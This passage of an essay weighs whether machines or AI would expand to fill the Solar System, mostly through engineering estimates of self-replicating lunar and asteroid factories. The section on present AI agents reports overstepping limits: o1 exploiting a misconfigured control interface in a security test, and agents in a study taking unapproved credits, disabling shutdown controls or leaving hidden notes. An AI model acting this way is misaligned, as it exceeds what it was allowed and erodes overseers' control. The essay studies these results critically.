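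Of these four agents, only the one that wants endless proofs has a strong reason to expand under nearly all conditions. Whether the others do depends on the resources required, the delays and the risks. Bostrom is right that expansion would tempt most of them if it took very few resources, but whether it takes so few still has to be shown in the rest of the argument.

### Settling for enough

Perhaps designers could build systems that stop at a few gigawatts. Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace this idea to Herbert Simon, who suggested in 1956 that an agent could "satisfice", carrying out any plan that passes a set threshold instead of searching for the best one. Yudkowsky responds to it in a MIRI essay mainly about whether a superintelligence would leave Earth its sunlight.

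His more technical reply is that a satisficing system may build a successor that does not satisfice, just as a lazy person might find it easiest to create a hard-working servant, if they could. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the same point. The argument shows that a satisficer could choose to build a maximiser, since doing so would meet its threshold, but many other plans would meet it too. An agent that needs 32 paperclips can make them, which is far easier than designing a superintelligence. The argument is stronger for hard goals. If the threshold is a cure for ageing, building a more capable and less restrained successor may be the easiest adequate plan, and the designers would need to rule it out.

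Yudkowsky also argues that developers will keep replacing unambitious systems. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, the company would call it a failure and build another. Even if OpenAI stopped, Meta or some other company would continue. Companies want systems that can cure cancer, and he thinks training an AI on harder and harder problems teaches it to be tenacious.

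His example is o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. In a security test, o1 was asked to break into a program and read a hidden string of text, but a fault had prevented the program from starting. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface on the machine running the test, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the hidden text.

The example supports Yudkowsky's claim about tenacity, but tenacity is different from seeking unlimited resources. o1's task was complete once it had read one string of text. A customer who orders a cancer drug also wants a system that works hard on the drug and then stops, since every extra data centre it takes over costs someone money. Developers have a commercial reason to build systems that keep acquiring resources only where doing so is profitable.

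Yudkowsky's third reply is that an AI's goals may have many parts, and one part without an upper limit is enough to make more energy worth having. If training produces a hundred loosely controlled goals, he thinks at least one will probably be of this kind. That is plausible for goals that nobody designed or checked, but it is a guess about what training produces. His overall position does have an advantage, because the hope that systems will settle for enough fails if even one powerful system keeps seeking more and the others cannot stop it.

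### What present AI agents do

Critics have also objected that AI systems do not have goals of this kind. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, a blog post from the European research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, argues that a chess program searches only the chess moves that people have defined for it. Robbing a bank is not a chess move, so no amount of computing power would bring it into the search. The post concedes that a system with options beyond the game might well find the tactics Omohundro describes.

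This is a good objection to Omohundro's example if the robot is an ordinary chess program. It is much weaker against current AI agents, which write code, run commands and use networks, and have many options that nobody listed in advance. Thorstad raises a more lasting doubt about whether it is right to describe AI systems as having goals and choosing whatever best achieves them.

The best recent evidence comes from *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), which tested ten AI models on seven realistic office tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a cloud service was about to run short of money, and the agent could take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, it could submit a computing job through an account with a higher quota than its own. Other shortcuts involved disabling shutdown controls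 or leaving hidden notes for future sessions. Each task had eight versions, which differed in whether the shortcut was forbidden, whether it was useful and whether the official procedure worked.

The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising the number from 4 runs in 210 to 37. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. When the shortcut was permitted, making it useless lowered the rate by 7.6 percentage points, which suggests that the models took it partly because it helped.

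These results give some support to Omohundro's idea that agents take resources when doing so serves their task, but none to the idea of unlimited acquisition. In one run, the model GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and took exactly 500 credits from another team. Faced with the same shortfall, GPT-5.5 reported it and left the task unfinished. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of coherent strategic planning against users' wishes. But the tasks were short, and none let an agent build up resources over months, which is where a drive to expand would matter.

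### Machines that gather and copy most

Machines could spread by selection, as bacteria do, even if none of them had a goal in any meaningful sense. In the research division that Moravec's bankrupt company leaves running in space, machines that copied themselves would soon outnumber those that did not.

In a 1995 interview with Wired, summarised by Elon University, Moravec predicted that such machines would soon turn all the local material into more machines and use all the available sunlight. He expected little open warfare, because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces".

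For selection to work, machines must make copies that inherit their design, the designs must differ, and the differences must affect how many copies survive. Selection is very powerful when only some machines copy themselves, but much weaker when they all do and some are only slightly greedier. Suppose that one machine in a population of a million makes 10 per cent more copies per generation than the rest, which double each time. After forty generations, its descendants' share has grown only 45-fold, to about one in 22,000. By then the asteroid belt would provide only about two tonnes of material per machine, so the raw material would run out long before the greedier design became common.

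After that, machines could grow only by taking material from one another or using their own better. Moravec (1993) expected entities in space that failed to keep up with their neighbours to be eaten. But he did not think that greed alone would win, because trustworthy entities would find it easier to trade and form joint ventures, and a good reputation would be a great advantage in a community of immortals with excellent memories. He also expected each entity to keep a rarely altered "constitution" of basic principles, so that changes, whether harmful or useful, would spread slowly. Engineers could slow selection further by checking every copy against the original and scrapping any that differed.

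Selection also cannot begin until there are self-copying machines that nobody controls. Moravec suggests this might happen if the owner of an asteroid factory went bankrupt, but somebody would have to build the factory first, and creditors would usually sell such a valuable asset rather than abandon it.

### Owners who want more

The simplest reason for a machine to expand is that its owner finds the work profitable and tells it to. Moravec thought robots would make ordinary goods so cheap that companies could earn little from them and would have to keep inventing new products to survive. He expected fully automated companies to move first to places on Earth that people find too hot, dry, remote or far underground. A research division in space could send its results home by radio, which is much cheaper than shipping metal. Orbital data centres appeal partly for the same reason.

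But profit depends on customers, and Moravec did not expect robots to buy things for pleasure. In his account, the money comes mainly from people, whose needs are large but limited. If ten billion people each used 100 kilowatts, more than forty times today's average, they would need about 10^15 watts, only 0.6 per cent of the sunlight that Earth intercepts. Ordinary consumption could pay for an asteroid mine if it were cheaper than one on Earth, but it would not require a Dyson swarm.

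Competition could raise demand much further. Bostrom observes that people accumulate a great deal of wealth for status and influence, which depend on having more than others. Companies racing to build the most capable AI, or countries racing to build the strongest defences, have no natural stopping point, because how much each considers enough depends on what its rivals have. But they could agree to stop, as countries have sometimes done with weapons.

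## Whether machines could copy themselves from lunar and asteroid material

In 1979, a NASA working group estimated that machinery able to copy itself could build a large industry in space much faster than an ordinary factory could. According to Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the group imagined landing 100 tonnes of machinery on the Moon to make a million tonnes of solar cells. The work would take 6,000 years if the machinery made only solar cells, but less than 20 if it first made more machinery like itself.

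The forecast that machines will fill the Solar System therefore depends on machines that can turn rock into working copies of themselves, which nobody has yet built. Von Neumann worked out the logic of self-copying, and the remaining obstacles lie in chemistry, precision and electronics.

### One description with two uses

Von Neumann's machine, which both follows and duplicates a single description of itself, is simple enough to write as a formula. Call the constructor A, the copier B and the controller C, and let f(X) stand for a description of any machine X. The complete machine is then

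(A + B + C) + f(A + B + C)

Freitas and Merkle explain that the scheme also lets the machines do useful work. Let D be any other machine, such as one that makes solar cells. With the description f(A + B + C + D), the offspring has a D as well as the ability to reproduce. Such machines can also evolve, because if an error alters only the part of the description that covers D, then A, B and C still work and pass the error on.

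Von Neumann pictured his machine in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up a part, checks whether its instructions call for that part, and either attaches it or throws it back. How much the machine achieves by copying itself this way depends on how complete the parts already are. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, mention a robot that "reproduces" by pushing a fuse into a twin that is otherwise complete. At the other extreme, a description that placed every atom would be hopelessly long. According to *From Idea to Reality*, von Neumann thought the parts should be chosen by common sense and be "neither too large nor too small".

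The NASA team proposed four phases of development, which also work as a scale for judging any claim about self-replication:

- **Phase A:** A robot arm builds a copy of itself from finished parts and loads its own program into the copy. The copy must then build another, to show that it has inherited the ability.
- **Phase B:** The robot also builds other useful things from finished parts.
- **Phase C:** The robot receives only metal bars, sheets and ingots. It has to make every part, including the parts of the machines that make parts.
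- **Phase D:** The system receives only soil and ore.

Von Neumann's scheme settles the logic of Phase A. A factory on an asteroid would have to reach Phase D.

### What closure means

Engineers use "closure" for the share of its parts, materials, energy and instructions that a replicating system can supply without imports. Matter closure means the system can get every material it contains from local rock. Parts closure means it can shape those materials into every component. Energy closure means it has enough power, in the right form, to run itself and build the next copy. Information closure means it can direct all this work without outside instructions.

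Parts closure is difficult because each machine added to make parts has new parts of its own. A factory that needs gears must have a gear cutter, and the gear cutter contains a motor, a hardened blade and a dozen other parts that the factory must also make. Suppose each part added to the list requires, on average, m more parts to produce it. A design that starts with 10,000 different parts ends with 10,000 ÷ (1 − m) parts. If m is 0.5, the list grows to 20,000 parts, and if m is 0.9, it grows to 100,000. If m is 1 or more, the list never ends. Designers can lower m by using the same few motors, shafts and fasteners everywhere.

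Georg von Tiesenhausen and Wesley Darbro, who were associated with the NASA team, argued that closure must be possible because all existing machines contain a finite number of parts, which a finite number of machines can make. Earth's economy proves this, but a system with a finite number of parts and machines could still be as large as Germany. Freitas and Gilbreath acknowledge that nobody knows the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

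How many parts a factory can make, and how fast, matters as well as how many kinds. A factory that can make only one electric motor a month would need over forty years to finish a copy that needs 500.

### Why 95 per cent is not enough

Engineers usually measure closure by mass, which can be misleading. The lunar plan by Metzger and colleagues starts with about 7.7 tonnes of excavators, chemical plants, printers and robots, including only about 390 kilograms of electronics. If lunar industry made everything except the electronics, it would reach 95 per cent closure by mass, but the excavators and robots it built would not work without them.

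Ball bearings cause a similar problem. They are a tiny share of a machine's weight, but they need hard steel and very precise grinding, and a motor without them soon wears out.

Some of the missing items are needed to process raw material and do not become part of the finished machine. The NASA team planned to dissolve lunar minerals in hydrofluoric acid, which contains fluorine. By the team's figures, a tonne of soil from the Moon's dark plains contains 174 grams of fluorine, of which a plant might recover 93 per cent. If the plant lost more than about 160 grams for every tonne of soil it processed, it would eventually run out of fluorine. It would also have to save enough to fill the tanks of its first copy.

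Freitas and Gilbreath report that earlier studies of space factories that did not have to replicate found that 90 to 96 per cent closure was attainable. Engineers call the remaining parts "vitamin parts" because the system needs them only in small amounts but cannot work without them.

The team also calculated how much soil a factory would have to process to provide all its own materials. For each element n, the amount of soil per kilogram of product is

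R = O ÷ (E × I)

where O is the element's share of the product, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction the plant manages to extract. If half of a machine is iron, and the soil is 13.2 per cent iron, then R is 0.5 ÷ (0.93 × 0.132), or about 4 kilograms. If one per cent of the machine is copper, R is about 750 kilograms, because the soil contains only 14 parts per million of copper. A plant that extracts all its elements from the same soil needs to dig only enough for the scarcest one.

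| Mix of elements in the product | Number of elements | Soil needed for full closure (kg per kg) |
|---|---|---|
| The NASA team's factory design | 18 | 45 |
| Average non-fuel materials in US consumption, 1968 | 28 | 1,631 |
| US industrial materials, 1972–76 | 84 | 2,984 |

All three mixes reach 90 per cent closure with 2 to 14 kilograms of soil. The last tenth requires up to several hundred times as much digging, so it makes sense to import it or design the machines to do without it. A 100-tonne copy would need 4,500 tonnes of soil with the NASA design and about 300,000 tonnes with the full range of American industrial materials.

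For these figures, the team assumed that the plant could extract 93 per cent of every element, which is reasonable for iron but very optimistic for an element present at a few parts per million.

### A walk through the lunar factory

The organisers of the 1980 study had meant to avoid the controversial subject of full self-replication. Freitas and Merkle recount that NASA's head, Robert Frosch, visited in the third week and insisted that the study include it, and four participants formed a separate team.

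Their factory begins as a 100-tonne seed. After it lands, robots put up temporary solar panels and navigation beacons and level the ground. Five paving robots then melt the soil with focused sunlight to form slabs of basalt, and over a year of work they lay a round platform 120 metres across. The machines on it work in stages:

1. **Digging.** Robots like small front loaders strip soil from a ring-shaped pit around the platform and carry it to hoppers. They later refill the inner edge of the pit with waste, which gives the factory new ground to grow on.
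2. **Separating.** An electric field sorts the ground minerals in a liquid. Acid and other chemicals then break the minerals down into oxygen, silicon, aluminium, iron and the rest.
3. **Forming parts.** Solar furnaces melt the metals and basalt, and a robot casts them in moulds. Lasers trim any part that has to fit closely. The wires are aluminium wrapped in spun basalt, which avoids both copper and plastic.
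4. **Assembly.** Robots collect parts from a warehouse, join them into larger units and inspect these before using them. Mobile robots carry the finished units to the edge of the platform, where the factory is growing.
5. **Power and control.** A roof of solar cells covers the whole platform, three or four metres up. The main computer sits partly buried in the centre, where soil protects it from radiation.

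| Subsystem | Mass (tonnes) | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Paving and mining robots, beacons | 17 | Up to 20 kW |
| Chemical processing | 15–76 | 0.4–11 MW |
| Making parts | 0.1–20 | 0.3–345 kW |
| Assembly, storage, transport and repair | 6–7 | 56–76 kW |
| Main computer | 2 | 37 kW |
| Solar roof | 22 | – |
| Total | 63–146 | 0.5–11.5 MW |

The total of about 100 tonnes is less certain than it looks. The team chose that figure in advance, partly because NASA could imagine launching it, and then checked that the estimates were consistent with it. The range for making parts, the step on which parts closure depends, spans a factor of about 150. The team also listed, in brackets, three tonnes for making electronics, but left them out of the lower total.

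The factory would also have little power to spare. A roof 120 metres across has an area of 11,300 square metres, so cells that convert 15 per cent of sunlight would produce about 2.3 megawatts at noon and nothing during the two-week lunar night. The noon output exceeds the 1.7 megawatts the team expected the factory to need, but it is only a fifth of what the factory would need if the chemistry used as much power as the team feared. Even at 1.7 megawatts, each kilogram of new factory takes over 500 megajoules, nearly seven times Shubov's figure for extracting a kilogram of aluminium.

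Information looked like a serious problem in 1980 and now looks half-solved. The team estimated that a full description of the factory would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card today. Somebody still has to do the harder part, which is writing instructions that let robots find a jammed conveyor, work out why it jammed and repair it with what they have.

Inspection has to be very good, because a copy inherits its parent's faults. If a factory contains 100,000 parts and one part in 10,000 is bad, each copy starts with ten bad parts. Software can be copied perfectly, and Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, proposes error-correcting codes to prevent copying errors, but hardware has no equivalent. A worn lathe makes a slightly inaccurate lathe, which makes a worse one, unless the factory can check its work against something that does not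 wear, such as the wavelength of a laser.

Freitas and Gilbreath describe the design as a proof of principle and its numbers as crude estimates. To prove parts closure, engineers would have to list every type of screw, spring and washer in the factory and show that the factory can make each one. The team argued that parts closure was plausible but did not compile the list. Frosch said in 1979 that the technology already existed and that development would take "a decade or so". He left NASA in 1981, and the new leadership did not fund the work.

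### A factory with people in charge

Self-replication is much less difficult if the factory does not have to be independent. Shubov proposes a "guided" self-replicating factory, which would make simple parts and machines from local material, import the most complicated ones, and rely on human operators. These would be astronauts on Mercury, on Mars or in the asteroid belt, but operators could run a factory on the Moon from Earth.

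His choice of engine shows the trade-off for such a factory. A one-megawatt turbine driven by potassium vapour would weigh four or five tonnes but would have to come from Earth. A Stirling engine, which uses heat to move pistons, would weigh 18 to 30 tonnes for the same power, but it is much simpler to make, so the factory might build it from local metal. Each engine made there would save a delivery of up to five tonnes but would take several times as much metal and work.

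Shubov is more pessimistic than the NASA team about full independence. He thinks designing the system that shapes and assembles parts might alone take hundreds of thousands of expert-years. By comparison, the whole 1980 summer study took about 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's work. He also says a fully automatic factory might come only after people have colonised the Solar System.

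Remote control also works much better on the Moon than farther out. A signal takes about 2.5 seconds to reach the Moon and return. Metzger and colleagues would handle this delay by having operators work in a simulation, which the robots on the Moon then imitate. A signal to the middle of the asteroid belt and back takes roughly 30 to 60 minutes, so an operator would see a part slip many minutes after it happened. A factory there therefore needs either a crew or robots that can work without human help, and the self-replicating machines that Schmidhuber forecasts would need such robots.

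### Ellery's motors and vacuum tubes

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, has tried to build the parts of a self-replicating machine. He argues that a machine able to print motors and electronics could make nearly everything else, because excavators, printers and robot arms are all arrangements of motors under electronic control. He starts from RepRap, a 3D printer that can print many of its own plastic parts but needs people to supply the motors, metal and circuits.

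| Task | What Ellery's group has made | What remained a design in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Motors | A prototype with many printed parts, but with wound coils and some assembly by hand | A motor that needs no manual work |
| Electronics | A two-neuron circuit that steers a small rover around obstacles | Printed vacuum tubes |
| Printing | Molten aluminium alloy deposited on silicone plastic | A finished printer for metal and plastic together |
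| Self-assembly | A printed motor and gears that move two jointed panels | Modules that assemble into robots |
| Materials | – | A complete chain from rock to printer feedstock |

His plan for electronics replaces microchips with vacuum tubes, the glass valves of early radios and computers. Making a tube requires only modest conditions and a few materials, chiefly tungsten, nickel, glass and an iron alloy called Kovar. But tubes are bulky and use a lot of power. ENIAC, the American computer of the 1940s, had about 18,000 of them and drew about 150 kilowatts, or eight watts per tube. The NASA team thought its factory would need about 16 billion bits of working memory. With one such tube per bit, the memory alone would draw over 100 gigawatts.

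Ellery would wire the tubes into small analogue neural networks, which calculate using the strength of a current, rather than into an ordinary digital computer. His rover shows that a simple reflex needs very little hardware. Managing a factory, including scheduling repairs and diagnosing faults, is much harder, and nobody has shown that a practical number of tubes could do it.

His plan reuses its chemical reagents. To get metal, the factory would place powdered metal oxide in molten calcium chloride at 900 to 1,000°C and pass a current through it. The oxygen leaves the powder and combines with a carbon electrode to form carbon monoxide or dioxide, leaving pure metal behind. The process doesn't consume the calcium chloride, but it wears away the electrode, so the factory must recover the carbon from the gas and make a new one. Carbon and chlorine are both scarce in lunar soil, so the factory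 could lose very little of either during recycling.

Asteroids suit this chemistry better because they contain carbon and native metal. Carbon monoxide can separate the metal because it combines with nickel at 55°C and ordinary pressure to form a gas, and reversing the reaction releases pure nickel. The reaction with iron requires 175°C and a hundred times the pressure.

The mechanical work, however, gets harder. On a rocky asteroid one kilometre across, a one-tonne digger would press on the ground about as hard as a 30-gram weight does on Earth. The digger would push itself into space unless it gripped the rock firmly.

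Ellery's evidence is strongest for motors, where he has working hardware. His view that everything else follows from motors and electronics underrates the chemical plant, which also needs pumps, seals and pipes that can hold hot salt or acid for years. His schedule has also slipped. In *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value* (2017), Ellery expected a working prototype like RepRap in six years. By 2022 he had not yet printed a vacuum tube, and in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) he still called self-replication a "near-term capability".

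### What machines have done so far

Engineers have made progress on separate steps, mostly on Earth. By 2020, researchers at the University of Glasgow and the European Space Agency had used the molten-salt process to remove about 96 per cent of the oxygen from simulated lunar soil, leaving a powder of mixed metals. In 2023, NASA engineers heated simulated soil with a laser in a vacuum chamber and extracted oxygen as carbon monoxide. The same year, Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, announced that it had made solar cells and wire from simulated soil.

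Real lunar soil is too precious for large tests. In 2024, Chinese scientists reported heating grains from the Chang'e-5 mission until hydrogen trapped in them combined with oxygen to form water, with a yield equivalent to more than 50 kilograms per tonne of soil. On Mars, a device on NASA's Perseverance rover made 122 grams of oxygen between 2021 and 2023, but it used air, which requires no digging or sorting.

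Manufacturing in orbit has so far relied on materials from Earth. In 2024, the American company Varda returned a capsule with crystals of an antiviral drug that it had grown in orbit. That year, a European printer on the International Space Station made its first metal parts, using steel wire launched from Earth.

Robots do well where people have arranged everything for them. The Japanese company FANUC has for years used robots to help build robots, which comes close to Phase A, but the parts arrive finished and people maintain the plant. Ellery argues in his 2025 paper that today's language-based AI suits the human social world better than the physical one because it does not learn by sensing and moving. Companies are now training robots to learn that way, so this objection may not last. Robots in a lunar factory would still have to work for months in abrasive dust and repair one another.

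None of these demonstrations turned soil into a finished machine. Several cover part of Phase D and one comes close to Phase A, but work on Phase C, in which a system makes all the parts of its own part-making machines, has hardly begun.

### The trouble with chips

Semiconductors are the hardest components for a self-replicating lunar factory to make, because they require extreme purity and precision. The Moon has the ingredients, since silicon is plentiful there and the other elements that give a chip its electrical properties are needed only in traces. But chipmakers start with silicon that has less than about one foreign atom in a billion, then take it through hundreds of steps with very pure gases, acids and light-sensitive coatings, each of which needs its own plant. The most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, weigh more than 150 tonnes apiece, so one of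 them would outweigh NASA's entire seed factory.

A lunar industry would not need the best chips. Metzger and colleagues expect the first lunar chips to have far fewer transistors than chips from Earth, and older designs take much smaller machines to make. Even so, they allow for 80 tonnes of construction equipment just to build dust-free buildings for making electronics. In their plan, lunar factories would make 90 per cent of their own electronics at first, then 95, 99 and finally 100 per cent.

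Chips weigh so little that they could still be imported from Earth. If machines on the Moon made 99 per cent of their electronics, the remaining one per cent would weigh about four kilograms for each 7.7-tonne set of machines. A single 12-tonne cargo would then hold enough for some 3,000 sets, or 24,000 tonnes of machinery. For a company that wants to sell propellant or build a few large structures in orbit, this would be as good as making everything on the Moon, and it would avoid the hardest engineering in the project.

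This works for a long time but not at every scale. A billion tonnes of machinery, about half the weight of the steel the world makes in a year, would need over 40,000 such cargoes. Metzger and colleagues conclude that if the industry keeps doubling, even tiny chips will become too expensive to launch within a few decades. An industry growing large enough to build a Dyson swarm would have to make its own chips.

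Imports also give the supplier some control over the factory. If the ownerless research division in Moravec's story bought its processors from Earth and the supplier stopped selling them, it could run on spares for some years but could not multiply.

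## How fast a replicating industry could grow

A factory that copies itself once a year has about a thousand descendants after ten years and a million after twenty, provided that every copy does the same and none wears out. The mass of such an industry after a time t is

M(t) = M₀ · 2^(t/T)

where M₀ is its mass at the start and T is its doubling time, the time in which it doubles its mass or output.

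The starting mass has little effect on how long growth takes. A 100-tonne seed factory would have to double 54 times to equal the mass of the asteroid belt. Starting with a seed ten times as heavy would remove just over three of those doublings, whereas halving the doubling time would halve the total time. Shubov estimates that growing from a first colony to a Dyson swarm would take about 50 doublings, or 50 years if the doubling time is one year and 500 if it is ten.

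### The energy limit on doubling time

Machines cannot multiply faster than their energy supply allows. Suppose that making a kilogram of new industry takes E joules, including digging, refining, shaping and assembly, and that each existing kilogram yields p watts for growth. An industry of mass M then has pM watts to spend, so it adds pM/E kilograms every second. It always grows by the same fraction of its size, p/E per second, which makes the growth exponential with a time constant of E/p. In that time the industry grows 2.72-fold. Doubling takes 0.69 times as long (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2), so

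T = 0.69 E/p

If E is 100 megajoules per kilogram and p is 10 watts per kilogram, the time constant is ten million seconds, or 116 days, and the doubling time is 80 days. The 80-day figure assumes that every new kilogram starts work at once. If a copy does nothing until it is complete, doubling takes the full 116 days.

| Energy to make 1 kg (MJ) | Power for growth per kg (W) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
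| 100 | 10 | 80 days |
| 500 | 10 | 1.1 years |
| 100 | 1 | 2.2 years |
| 500 | 1 | 11 years |

The first row's energy figure is optimistic, since it is little more than the energy needed to extract aluminium. NASA's 1980 lunar factory is closer to the rows with 500 megajoules. The value of p depends mostly on the weight of the power plant. Shubov cites designs for large space reactors that would produce roughly 50 to 90 watts per kilogram, so if the power plant made up a fifth of the industry's mass, p would be 10 to 18. Nobody has built any of these reactors. NASA's concept for a lunar reactor would weigh just under six tonnes and produce 40 kilowatts, which would reduce p to little more than 1.

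Power sold to customers cannot be used for growth. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) models machines on Mars that build and launch solar satellites using a share of the electricity those satellites generate. In the model, exponential growth begins after 115 years if the share is 30 per cent, but has not begun after 125 years if it is 10 per cent.

Living things grow much faster than any of this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites duckweed, which can double in under two days, and a bacterium that can double in under ten minutes. It suggests that industry might one day approach the doubling times of fruit flies. But duckweed needs only about 70 watts per kilogram to double in two days, because a kilogram of dry plant matter stores less than 20 megajoules. A thin leaf in sunlight can supply that. An industry that needed 100 megajoules per kilogram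 would require 400 watts per kilogram to double as quickly. The best solar cells can deliver this near Earth, but a whole factory could not, because its furnaces and robots add mass without generating power.

The same work also estimates that robots on Earth could double in number within months, because each might earn back its cost in under half a year. That is a financial return, and it depends on the robots' owners being able to buy what they want from existing mines and factories, which an asteroid doesn't have.

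### Six generations on the Moon

Metzger and colleagues used a spreadsheet to model how an industry might grow from a small delivery of machines to the Moon. The first set weighs 7.7 tonnes and has five excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a solar-cell maker, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and a power station. It draws 64 kilowatts and makes four kilograms of parts an hour.

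This set could not copy itself, because it cannot make electronics or good alloys. Instead it makes a cruder set of machines, which makes a better one, and so on:

| Generation | Weight compared with the same machines from Earth | What Earth still sends | Who controls the robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Everything | People on Earth |
| 2 and 2.5 | 2.5 times | Boxes of electronics, whole robots | People on Earth |
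| 3 | 1.5 times | Chips, and the robots' cameras, motors and computers | People on Earth, with trials of autonomy |
| 4 | 1 | Fewer chips | Robots, under close supervision |
| 5 | 1 | Very little | Robots, under loose supervision |
| 6 | 1 | Nothing | Robots, almost entirely |

Each step takes two years, and most machines are retired once they have built their successors. If the printers run at full speed, the industry roughly doubles every year and is self-sufficient after about 12 years, with some 40,000 tonnes of equipment and as many as 100,000 robots. By then it has needed 41 tonnes of cargo from Earth. If the machines make parts at half that rate, the industry stays near 100 tonnes for most of the period and ends with 156 tonnes and 60 robots, about eight years behind the faster version, but it needs only 12 tonnes of cargo. Slower growth requires less cargo because fewer machines need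 imported electronics before the industry can make its own on the Moon.

The ice at the lunar poles is limited, so Metzger and colleagues want to move the centre of industry to the asteroid belt as soon as possible. In the fifth generation, the lunar industry would set aside material for six spacecraft, each weighing 20 tonnes empty. Together they would carry 72 tonnes of machinery and robots to the belt, using about 1,400 tonnes of propellant from the Moon. If the industry then tripled every year, it would use more energy than the United States in 11 years and a million times as much after 12 more. Tolley (2017), in *A Vision to Bootstrap the Solar System Economy*, assumes that the industry doubles every year and calculates that it would need one per cent of the belt's mass after 50 years, and all of it within another decade.

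The tripling is the weakest part of the forecast. It applies a growth rate from the Moon to the asteroid belt, though a solar panel on the Moon gets seven times as much sunlight as one in the middle of the belt. Metzger and colleagues mention that collectors in the belt would have to be much larger, but they do not slow the growth to allow for building them.

On the Moon, the result depends mainly on how fast the printers work. Each printer's full rate is half a kilogram an hour, while commercial machines at the time managed 0.10 to 0.15. At 0.1 kilograms an hour, a 300-kilogram printer running 70 per cent of the time would take six months to print its own weight, and a generation could take ten years. Metzger and colleagues suggest printing moulds and casting most of the parts, which they think would easily reach one kilogram an hour. Shubov's figures support this, since he estimates that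 ordinary metalworking machines, working in sequence, could turn out their own weight in finished parts every 12 to 20 days.

A modest difference in sunlight can have a large effect on the industry's final size. On a high ridge near a pole, the industry might run 70 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent nearer the equator. Running at 40 per cent cuts output by a factor of 1.75, but the final industry is more than ten times smaller because the loss compounds with each generation. Over five generations, a factor of 1.75 grows to about 16. Ellery would avoid the long lunar night by using nuclear reactors built from lunar resources, but then the factory would have to make reactors as well.

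Slow robots would be less of a problem. If they took three times as long to assemble each machine, the project could either send more robots from Earth, raising the landed mass to 83 tonnes, or run six to eight years longer.

In *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, reproduces the original figure of 24.5 tonnes of parts a year for the first set of machines. He then reduces the printing rate to 0.1 kilograms an hour, cuts the working time to 40 per cent and assumes that one part in five fails inspection. With these assumptions, output falls to 2.24 tonnes a year, and the electricity used for each kilogram of usable parts rises from 58 to 364 megajoules.

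Turyshev does not recalculate the later generations, but the effect on the second can be estimated. A second-generation set would weigh about 19 tonnes because of its poor alloys. The first set could make that in nine months at the original rate, but would need eight and a half years at the lower rate. If the machines retired after two years, they would have made less than a quarter of their replacement, and the industry would die out.

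### Trillions of factories by 2050

Schmidhuber predicts "trillions of self-replicating robot factories" in the asteroid belt by 2050. Under the growth law, one factory would have to double about 40 times to reach a trillion, which is about 2^40, and once or twice more to reach two to four trillion.

| First factory starts work | Doubling time needed to reach a trillion by 2050 |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 6 months |
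| 2035 | 4.5 months |
| 2040 | 3 months |
| 2045 | 6.5 weeks |

The asteroid belt has more than enough material for a trillion factories. At 100 tonnes each, they would weigh 10^14 tonnes, or about 0.004 per cent of the belt's mass. If their number kept doubling every six months, they would use up the rest in a little over seven years.

The constraint is time, because the more detailed designs take longer than six months to double. A six-month doubling is physically possible, since the favourable energy calculation gives 80 days. NASA's lunar factory would need 1.7 megawatts to make its own weight in a year, so it would double in about eight months if every part started work as soon as it was made. Shubov describes commercial solar panels that weigh 2.8 kilograms per square metre and convert 17.5 per cent of the light. In the middle of the asteroid belt, the factory would need about 140 tonnes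 of these instead of its original 22-tonne solar roof, so each copy would weigh about 220 tonnes. At the same energy per kilogram, the doubling time would rise to a year and a half, and 40 doublings would take 61 years. Lighter panels would shorten this, but they are harder for a factory to make.

A start in 2030 is even less likely than a six-month doubling. The lowest-fuel route from Earth to the middle of the belt takes about 15 months, so a complete factory would have to leave by late 2028, and as of October 2026 nobody has built a working one even on Earth. According to Turyshev, NASA and the US Department of Energy aim to develop a lunar reactor by 2030. NASA has asked for at least 100 kilowatts, about a seventeenth of what the 1980 factory would need. According to *Robotic Asteroid Mining* (Tolley, 2017), SpaceFab, a start-up that wanted to build self-replicating mining robots, hoped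 in 2017 to have its first mining craft ready in about 15 years.

Very capable AI might bring these dates forward, but experts disagree widely about how soon machines could run an industry alone. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests AI systems, expects AI that can run its own mines, factories and robots fairly soon. The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks this may never happen. Even if Cotra is right, the factory still has to reach the belt and work there.

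Schmidhuber's 2050 date is therefore very unlikely to be right. His later forecast, that expansion will begin this century, is much easier to satisfy. A factory that started in 2040 and doubled every 18 months would have a trillion descendants by 2100.

### Breakdowns, journeys and crowding

The growth law assumes that nothing breaks and that every copy has all the rock and sunlight it needs. Turyshev corrects for breakdowns with a simple formula:

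growth rate = βu − δ

Here u is the amount of new plant that each unit of existing plant can make in a year, β is the share of that capacity devoted to growth and replacement, and δ is the fraction of the plant that wears out each year. If an industry can make its own mass in a year, u is 1. If it reinvests everything and nothing wears out, it doubles in about eight months. If it reinvests half, it doubles in three and a half years when 30 per cent of its machines wear out each year, and does not grow when half of them do.

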